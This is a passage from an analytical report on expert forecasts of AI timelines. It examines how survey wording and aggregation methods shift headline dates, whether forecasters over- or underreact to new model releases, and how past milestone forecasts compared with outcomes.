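A separate survey in 2019 also found shorter timelines when the question fixed the probabilities. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked 289 researchers about a slightly easier milestone, at which machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Fixed probabilities made timelines about 43% shorter, with a range of roughly 17% to 61% based on the standard error. The paper reports 57% shorter, but its regression coefficient is −0.570 on the logarithm of years, and e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57, so timelines were 57% *as long*. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Alone, this would be modest evidence, but it agrees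 with the ESPAI rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, giving each the same framing as before. Answers in the fixed-years framing had changed detectably since 2016 (p = 0.03), while answers in the fixed-probabilities framing had not (p = 0.86). With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check the framing before concluding that experts have changed their minds.

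The effect doesn't appear in every survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, and found no significant difference in median dates between the framings (p = 0.88). However, researchers asked for probabilities gave a median of 70% by 2100, whereas those asked for years reached 90% by then. Respondents naming years couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. Perhaps the effect depends on the milestone, or on which years the survey offers.

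Differences in wording make dates from different surveys hard to compare. Earlier surveys of HLMI timelines used the fixed-probability framing, while ESPAI gives equal weight to the fixed-probability and fixed-year framings. A difference between their dates could therefore come from the change in method, even if experts' opinions stayed the same.

### Every task, or every job?

ESPAI's organisers also vary the milestone. In 2023 they asked 1,714 people about HLMI and 774 others about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

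The two definitions match, except that HLMI refers to tasks and full automation refers to occupations. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

There is one real difference in what respondents had to assume. Only the HLMI question told them to suppose that science continues without major disruption. A person who fears a war or a collapse in research could therefore give a later date for full automation without any inconsistency. But this can explain the whole gap only if such fears are very strong. In the fixed-years framing, the average answers were a 55% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 25% chance of full automation within 50. Even if disruption always prevented full automation, respondents would need to give it a probability of at least

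1 − 25/55 ≈ 55%

That would be a surprisingly bleak view of the next half-century.

Some people also think that an occupation is more than its tasks, because a worker might have to decide which tasks need doing or fit them together. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between occupations and tasks is debatable. They add that respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. Forecasting adoption would be attribute substitution, though no one has shown that respondents did this.

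The 2016 answers are harder to reconcile. Respondents who had been undergraduates in North America put HLMI 74 years away, but the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, 124 years away. For those who had been undergraduates in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. It is hard to see why automating one desk job would take decades longer than making machines better and cheaper at every task.

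The order of the questions may be partly responsible. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Many chose jobs in computing, mathematics or science. They therefore already had a job that seemed hard to automate in mind when they answered the main question.

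Thinking about the last occupation to be automated could have improved the full-automation respondents' answers, since the date of full automation depends on that occupation. The date of HLMI likewise depends on the hardest task, but nothing prompted the HLMI respondents to look for it. The gap between the two dates might come from the full-automation respondents dwelling too much on hard cases, the HLMI respondents forgetting them, or both.

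### From three numbers to a headline year

Newspapers report a curve that respondents never see. It is made by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and then combining those curves. Both steps involve choices, and Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter.

Curve fitting mattered little. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves to each respondent's three answers, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

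The method of combining the curves mattered more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. If three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 90% that a milestone arrives by 2050, the average is 35% and the median is 10%. When most people think a milestone is unlikely by some year, a minority who think it nearly certain pull the average up. For later years, a few people who still doubt that it will ever arrive pull the average down.

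Averaging the years instead would not give a useful date, because the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. Around four "never" answers among the roughly 850 people given that framing would be enough to produce that mean.

Adamczewski's other major change was to pool the answers about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight. His recalculated dates are:

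| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for full automation differs slightly from the published 2116.) So the headline date could have been 2047 or 2073 without any respondent changing an answer. But it would be wrong to treat 2073 as the corrected date, because Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and only moderate confidence in pooling. He more firmly recommends showing how widely respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

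Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, leaving out the survey's later date of 2116 for full automation, and one gave both.

### A share of votes becomes a probability

Changing a question's wording after people have answered it can misrepresent their forecasts. LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress was a forecast of panelists' votes, but the organisers first reported it as a probability. In its November 2025 announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute did the same with the 28% figure for slow progress.

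In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the question concerned only the best match among three options, and that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. The institute had corrected the wording by December 2.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to win the most votes, and what share of the votes it will get. An adapted version of titotal's example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is

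0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is also the best answer to submit, because LEAP scores this question by squared error. A panelist who had the same view of the panel but answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. With a different view of the panel, the same answer would imply a different probability, so the published figure can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

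Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. The organisers had a sensible reason for the design, since they can count votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about how fast progress was. They also point out that their main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that an error in one question out of 18 doesn't undermine the rest. He proposes asking for the probability directly and adding a question about votes that the organisers can score.

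Bouchard also complained about anchoring. No scenario describes stagnation. Even in the slow one, AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots make coffee. A panelist who sees this labeled "slow" might use it as a starting point and expect more progress than they otherwise would. One LEAP report author replied that a respondent who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Settling the matter would require giving a random part of the panel a second version of the question with a less ambitious slow scenario. The same author said that LEAP was testing framing and would report the results later.

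### Where do the answers come from?

Because ESPAI's organisers assigned the framings at random, the two halves should have had about the same knowledge and opinions on average, so the wording must have caused most of the difference between their answers. The most likely explanation is that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out on the spot, using whatever the question makes prominent, whether that is a year, a probability or a hard-to-automate job. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

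Laypeople's answers can be even more sensitive to wording. In a 2023 study that Bouchard cites, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike. The LEAP author objected that very small probabilities pose their own measurement problem, so AI researchers' dates are unlikely to be nearly that sensitive.

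Respondents in both halves of the 2023 survey had lived through the same year of news, including the launch of GPT-4, so the news can't explain why one half gave dates twice as far away. People who form their answers on the spot may well be easily swayed by a striking recent result, but a researcher would have to vary what they read about AI to find out.

The experiments also don't show which framing is more accurate. If the evidence available in 2023 supported a particular median date for HLMI, at least one of the two groups of respondents missed it by 8.5 years or more, since the groups' answers were 17 years apart. Surveying more people with the same framing wouldn't remove this bias. The midpoint isn't necessarily right either, because the correct date could be earlier or later than both answers.

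Researchers could score the two framings separately on milestones that have since arrived. But if AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected, the fixed-probabilities answers would score better because they gave earlier dates, even if that framing didn't help people think. A fair comparison would need milestones from several periods, including some when progress was slower than expected.

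## Do experts move their dates too far after a striking result?

Forecasters should revise their dates when a new model comes out but not when a question is reworded, because only the model gives them new information about AI. They go too far if they revise by more than the evidence justifies, and in a simple case anyone can calculate how much that is.

### How much should one new model count?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI's time horizon doubles every seven months and a 50% chance that it doubles every four. Both rates are realistic. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the doubling time at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. Four months after the last leading model, a company releases a new one with exactly twice the horizon. How confident should the forecaster now be in the faster trend?

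The four-month trend implied growth of one doubling, and the seven-month trend implied 4/7, or 0.571, of a doubling. The result therefore matches the fast trend exactly and misses the slow one by 0.429 of a doubling. That would settle the matter if measurement were perfect, but METR estimates time horizons from a limited set of tasks. Assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The result is then

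exp(½ × (0.429 ÷ 0.5)²) ≈ 1.44

times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one. Starting from even odds, the forecaster's belief in the fast trend should rise from 50% to 1.44 ÷ 2.44, or about 59%.

For a milestone ten doublings beyond the new model, the wait is 40 months on the fast trend and 70 on the slow one. The expected wait should fall from 55 months to about 52. A forecaster who took the new model as proof of the fast trend would cut it by 15 months, to 40, which is more than five times the justified cut.

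Better evidence would justify a much bigger change. If the measurement error were only a tenth of a doubling, the same result should raise belief in the fast trend above 99.9%. Even with the original error, growth of three doublings over a full year should raise it to about 96%. So an expert may be right to move a date by years after one release, if the release provides precise evidence or completes a run of similar results. Experts should also be cautious after a disappointing release. A new model with no improvement at all should lower belief in the fast trend only from 50% to about 21%.

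Forecasters rarely state their alternatives or their margin of error, so outsiders usually can't calculate how much a single forecast should have changed. But with a long series of forecasts, researchers can look for patterns that sensible revisions would not produce.

### Two tests for a series of forecasts

A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. A forecaster who expects their probability to average 60% next month has reason to put it at 60% today. If a forecaster's revisions keep going the same way, the early ones were probably too small, and if each revision tends to reverse part of the one before, they were probably too large.

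This rule applies to the average revision, so forecasters can often predict which way they will probably move. Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result. This person has a 99% chance of moving up to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, so the expected change is zero. The rule also limits how confidently a forecaster can expect a large increase. Someone at 10% can give themselves at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 20%, because a 50% chance of being at 20% already contributes the full 10% to the average.

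Median years need more careful interpretation than probabilities, because they can drift predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year until it arrives. The median year is then always about 14 years away, so it moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. This is not an error, because the small chance of a sudden arrival balances the many small delays.

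Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced a test that compares revisions with outcomes. For each forecast, researchers calculate the revision (the new forecast minus the old one) and the error (the outcome minus the new forecast). They then fit

error = a + b × revision

If b is positive, errors tend to have the same sign as revisions, which indicates underreaction. If b is negative, they tend to have opposite signs, which indicates overreaction. Here are four invented milestones:

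| Milestone | First forecast | Revised forecast | Arrival | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2035 | 2031 | 2033 | −4 | +2 |
| B | 2030 | 2028 | 2029 | −2 | +1 |
| C | 2028 | 2030 | 2029 | +2 | −1 |
| D | 2032 | 2036 | 2034 | +4 | −2 |

The forecaster moved the date for milestone A four years earlier, when two would have been right. The other revisions also went twice as far as they should have, so b is −0.5. If the milestones had arrived in 2029, 2027, 2031 and 2038, every revision would have been too small and b would be +0.5.

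The constant a measures lateness unrelated to revisions. If all four milestones had arrived three years earlier than in the table, a would be −3 and b would still be −0.5. The forecaster's dates would be consistently too late, and the forecaster would also overreact to news. Most recent AI forecasts were too slow, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), but this doesn't show whether forecasters moved their dates too far or too little when a new model came out.

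### What economists and psychologists have found

Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied professional forecasters and other groups in the US and abroad, and found that average forecasts tend to underreact. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) also applied the test to individuals, using 22 series of forecasts from two US surveys on topics such as growth, unemployment and interest rates. Individuals mostly overreacted, while the averages of their forecasts mostly underreacted.

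Both findings can be true if forecasters have different information. Suppose some news about AI justifies moving a date four years earlier, but only one of four forecasters has heard it. That forecaster overreacts and moves the date six years earlier. The other three don't change their dates, so the average moves by only 1.5 years. Individuals can therefore overreact even when the survey average hardly changes.

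Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with a model called diagnostic expectations, which expresses Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness as an equation. In this model, forecasters give too much weight to outcomes that news has made more likely, so their forecasts move in the right direction but too far. Fitting the model to the surveys suggests that forecasters react about 50% more strongly than they should. In the example of the two trends, such a forecaster would reach about 63% instead of 59%, which is still far from treating one AI model as proof.

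Economists disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact to new information. Jeff Fuhrer examined three surveys, including one of the two that Bordalo and colleagues used, and found that respondents significantly underreact.

A long trend makes forecast errors harder to interpret. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, average forecasts of interest rates were consistently too high, probably because rates fell over the whole period and forecasters only partly adjusted. AI forecasters may face a similar problem if progress has sped up in a way they couldn't have foreseen. A forecaster who learns about a speed-up gradually and sensibly will make a run of errors in the same direction, which looks like underreaction.

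Experiments suggest when people overreact to new evidence and when they underreact. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, showed participants a sequence of red and blue balls. The balls came at first from an urn containing mostly red balls, but the experimenters' program could switch permanently to a mostly blue urn at any point. Participants judged how likely it was that the switch had happened. They knew how much the urns differed and how likely a switch was, but they paid too much attention to the balls and too little to these facts. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, call this tendency system neglect. Participants were most prone to overreact when the urns were similar and switches were rare, and to underreact when the urns were very different and switches were common.

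Massey and Wu built on earlier work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). If people know that a coin lands on one side 70% of the time but don't know which side, they find 4 heads in 5 flips more convincing evidence that it favors heads than 32 heads in 60. But the 60 flips are better evidence, because only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters, and it is four in the 60 flips and three in the 5. If the coin was equally likely to favor either side at the start, the 5 flips should make you about 93% sure that it favors heads, and the 60 flips about 97%.

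A striking demonstration of a new model resembles the 5 flips, and a year of scores on many benchmarks resembles the 60 flips. If AI experts are prone to system neglect, the same person might overreact to the demonstration and underreact to the benchmarks, especially after the pace of progress has changed. This is an inference from experiments with balls and coins, but it would explain how experts' forecasts could be both volatile and late.

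### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. This was the largest shift in the survey's HLMI date, which had moved only from 2061 to 2060 in the previous six years. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival chatbots came out in the year before the 2023 survey, so the shift looks like a reaction to them.

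The organisers also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion. The question's framing doesn't explain the shift either. In 2023, even the respondents given the framing that tends to produce later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

Respondents may well have revised their date for HLMI more sharply than their dates for the narrower tasks it includes. Measured from late 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer, from 37 years away to 24. If researchers changed only their view of the pace of progress, they must have concluded that it would be about 1.5 times as fast as they had thought. A milestone nine years away would then have moved about three years closer. But the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only 1.0 year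 earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. A general speed-up would produce that average only if the typical task had been about three years away, but the organisers' 2023 forecasts put most tasks within ten years and a few much further off.

The chatbots may have impressed respondents, who let that impression affect their answers to the vaguest question most. Alternatively, a system that could write essays, code and legal letters may have been good evidence that general ability needs fewer separate breakthroughs, even if it was weak evidence about folding laundry. Researchers may also have underreacted between 2016 and 2022 and been catching up. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because different people answered each round and nobody recorded their reasons.

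Zhang and colleagues did follow individuals, in a quieter period. For the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The move to a later date is surprising, but the group was so small that it could easily be chance. Among all respondents, the date barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues calculated both of these dates with the same method, which differs from ESPAI's published one.

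In the same 2019 survey, researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2059 forecast from 2016. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may be the reason. If so, progress in language made researchers expect a closely related milestone much sooner but didn't change their forecast for HLMI. In 2023, by contrast, the HLMI forecast moved much further than the forecasts for most narrow tasks. Neither survey fits well with the simple explanation that excitement makes researchers expect every milestone sooner.

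LEAP provides the best recent evidence on individuals, though it covers AI's impact rather than dates. Panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for returning experts (from 7.86 to 8.06), by 0.39 for returning superforecasters (from 7.50 to 7.89) and by 0.07 for the public.

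These are small changes for nine months in which AI agents became widely useful, but some individual answers changed more than the averages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of returning participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. A change of that size is like switching between expecting AI to matter as much as electricity and expecting it to matter as much as agriculture. If these people had all been reacting to the same impressive models, far more of them should have raised their answers than lowered them. Much of the movement may be noise from people working out a new answer to a question they last considered nine months earlier.

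Superforecasters revised about twice as much as experts, which closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. They may have overreacted or started with forecasts that were too low, but nobody can check against the outcome until 2040.

### One group's dates, from late 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts several times a year and explains what changed, so there is an unusually detailed record of individual revisions. Two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have regularly given median dates for an Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

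| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Starting point |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

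*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists four main reasons for the April revision. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Finally, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", Anthropic's latest model.

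A rough calculation shows how much that last change mattered. Take the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours that stood in April 2026, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes about 12 doublings, and reaching one year takes about 10.4. With steady doubling, the waits are:

- three years at 5.5 months per doubling: 66 months
- three years at 4 months per doubling: 48 months
- one year at 4 months per doubling: 42 months

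The faster trend removes 18 months, and the lower requirement removes another 6, which is about a quarter of the total. The group's own model gives shorter waits because it allows for accelerating growth, but the proportions should be roughly similar. Most of Kokotajlo's revision therefore came from measurements, though a sizeable minority reflected how impressed he was.

Being impressed by Opus 4.6 can be a legitimate reason to lower the time horizon required for an Automated Coder. If the model was more useful in practice than its measured horizon suggested, then models with a given horizon are more useful than Kokotajlo had thought, and an Automated Coder needs a shorter one. But the forecast already included Opus 4.6's time horizon. If he was impressed by the same coding ability that METR had measured, he counted one piece of evidence twice. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain what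 impressed him, so readers can't tell whether he did this. They also don't explain why the requirement fell to one year rather than, say, two.

By August the group had become less confident in this part of its method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They added two other estimates of the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts moved about half a year earlier.

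Kokotajlo was more restrained with the evidence this time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the speed-up from AI had grown from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. After an adjustment for an unusually strong model, this implied that the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling about every 3.5 months. He used 5 months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression that growth was slower. He put the current speed-up at 2 times and the level an Automated Coder would need at 20 times, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Combining methods brought his median to November 2027, with an 80% chance of a date between January 2027 and April 2030.

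Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

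Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all the contributors now expected AI to become able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. That milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, for which Lifland's August median had been January 2030, so his timeline had shortened by more than two years. METR's report was the biggest single influence, according to the post.

When a forecaster gives an event less than a 4% chance and it seems to happen, a large revision is reasonable, but its size should depend on how reliable the report is. Suppose a speed-up this large had a 4% chance of happening, and METR would report it 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one by mistake 10% of the time when there was none, the chance that the reported speed-up is real rises to only 25%. If METR made that mistake 1% of the time, the chance would rise to 77%.

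Lifland and colleagues also looked for other support. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI performs. A version of their main model gave February 2027, but it discarded every simulated future that disagreed with METR's estimate, so it isn't independent confirmation. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors.

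All three of the group's revisions in 2026 made its dates earlier. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four, so this is only slight evidence of underreaction. It doesn't support the idea that the group overreacted to Opus 4.6, since an overreaction in April should, on average, have been followed by later dates. However, the group had moved away from 2027 before returning to it, as the words "after all" in the November title indicate, and that earlier delay may have been an overreaction to a period when progress seemed slow.

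### GPT-5, and a revision towards later dates

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people and gave forecasters a reason to move their dates later. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

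Greenblatt did this even though progress had recently been faster than usual. By his figures, time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But at the start of the year he had taken seriously the possibility that companies could scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. That made the fastest scenarios less likely, and those were the ones in which automation came before 2029.

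Greenblatt also worked out what such a date would require. For an AI to reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days on average, and he expected it to double about every 170 days. Even if an AI reached that horizon, he thought the step from these tasks to running a whole research programme would probably take more than a year.

One reader asked why this wasn't an overreaction to a single release. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run, which would make it poor evidence of what the best possible model could do. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research that most of the revision didn't come from GPT-5, and that the release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year. He conceded that a different title might have been more accurate.

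This is plausible given the size of the change. Moving from 25% to 15% requires evidence that is about 1.9 times as likely if automation comes after 2029 as if it comes before. In the example of the two trends, a single on-trend model gave a factor of 1.44. A factor of 1.9 would be a large update from one release of uncertain meaning, but not from eight months of releases. However, the reply is the forecaster's own account of his reasons, given after someone had challenged him, and people aren't always right about why they changed their forecasts.

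Public opinion changed much more abruptly. Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend but that the public considered it a flop. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks, progress had sped up in September 2024 and continued at the faster rate throughout these swings in opinion.

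Steady progress can produce a sudden change in usefulness. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only 8% of the time, but at 99% per step it will succeed 61% of the time. Wiblin offers a similar explanation for the success of coding agents in late 2025. A programmer who notices the change has learned something about what AI can do today, but would be wrong to infer that the rate of progress has jumped by the same amount.

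Wiblin's forecast moved less than the public mood. He brought his expected date for AGI forward by about a year after reviewing the evidence from the first half of 2026. Time horizons had kept doubling every four months, but he gave this no weight because he had already expected it. That was the right way to treat it, provided he had been nearly sure the trend would continue.

### Seeing what you already expected

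Carlsmith argues that many people accept an abstract forecast that AI will improve, but it doesn't feel real to them until they use the improved system. They then revise their forecasts sharply, although the experience has given them little new information. He describes the problem as a disagreement between the head and the gut, and loosely connects the gut with System 1.

One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2023 paper in which researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. After seeing the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a friend had predicted such simulations months before, and Carlsmith had agreed. If he had thought about it, he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like that paper, so it should hardly have changed his view.

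His main concern is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, and he illustrates the mistake with numbers. Suppose you think there's an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be frighteningly intelligent. If it is, you will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Before the frightening model arrives, though, it doesn't feel real, and you might guess that you would put the risk at only 20% after seeing it. That guess makes your estimate today 18%. When the model arrives, your estimate jumps to 50%. The error was in the 18%, and you could have avoided it by predicting your reaction more accurately.

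The same argument applies to dates. In 2025, a forecaster might expect agents to become useful in 2026 and know that this would lead them to predict AGI by 2032, yet give a date of 2040 because useful agents still seem remote. When the agents arrive, the forecaster moves the date eight years earlier. Most of that revision corrects an earlier underreaction, even though it looks like an overreaction to a striking result. If this is common, a dramatic revision may make the forecast more accurate, and the new date may even still be too late. Overreaction would make the date too early, and only overreaction should lead to a partial reversal afterwards.

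Reactions up close are not always more accurate. Carlsmith points out that someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash more likely once aboard, and would do better to trust the estimate made at home. Familiarity can also weaken a reaction, because a feat that once sounded momentous may seem ordinary when it happens on your own computer. Carlsmith says that deciding which reaction to trust is a matter of judgement, and he generally sides with his future self, who will have more data. His evidence is mainly his own experience and analogies with war and illness. It makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how many forecasters it affects, or whether it affects their dates as well as their fears.

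### Has anyone run the tests on AI forecasts?

No published study appears to have regressed errors on revisions for forecasts of AI milestones, or to have tested systematically for drift. The existing records aren't well suited to these tests. ESPAI mostly surveys different people each time. The AI Futures Project follows the same few people, but it has changed its milestones and methods, and its main milestones haven't been reached. Todd's comparison of forecasts with outcomes covers how early or late the forecasts were (a), but testing for overreaction requires the relationship between revisions and errors (b).

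The FrontierMath forecasts in the AI Digest survey come closest to showing overreaction. The median forecast rose by roughly 16 points after o3's score and ended up about 4 points too high, so about a quarter of the rise was excess, as overreaction predicts. But this is a single question, different people answered before and after the news, and the switch from OpenAI's test to Epoch AI's may explain part of the error.

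LEAP could be used to test this properly because it follows individuals and already has some questions that will resolve within months. Its organisers would need to ask for the same forecast several times before each outcome, analyse individuals separately from the average, and include some questions on which AI did worse than expected.

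## How accurate have milestone forecasts been, and in which direction did they err?

Early predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed were too optimistic. Since 2021, most forecasts of AI's scores on particular tests have been too low, and AI researchers missed one result in mathematics by almost three decades. We have to compare old forecasts with what happened before deciding how far to trust a new one, because forecasters can revise their dates by the right amount after each new model and still be wrong on average if their first dates were too early or too late. The table lists the main recent forecasts in the order people made them.

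| Made | Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Gold, July 2025 |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Gold, July 2025 |
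| 2024 | AI researchers (ESPAI) | Year AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | 2026 |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Around the start of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
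| 2025 | LEAP experts | Chance AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | 60% | Solved, September 2026 |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |

### Human-level AI, twenty years away

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

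Armstrong and Sotala used these dates to test two popular sayings. The first is that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The researchers found little support for this, since only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death. They found more support for the second, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, compared with the 20% that would fall in a ten-year window if predictions were spread evenly over the next 50 years.

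The non-experts' predictions were similar, with 13 of 33 in that window. So were the 15 predictions that had already failed, most of which dated from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were not detectably better than amateurs' guesses.

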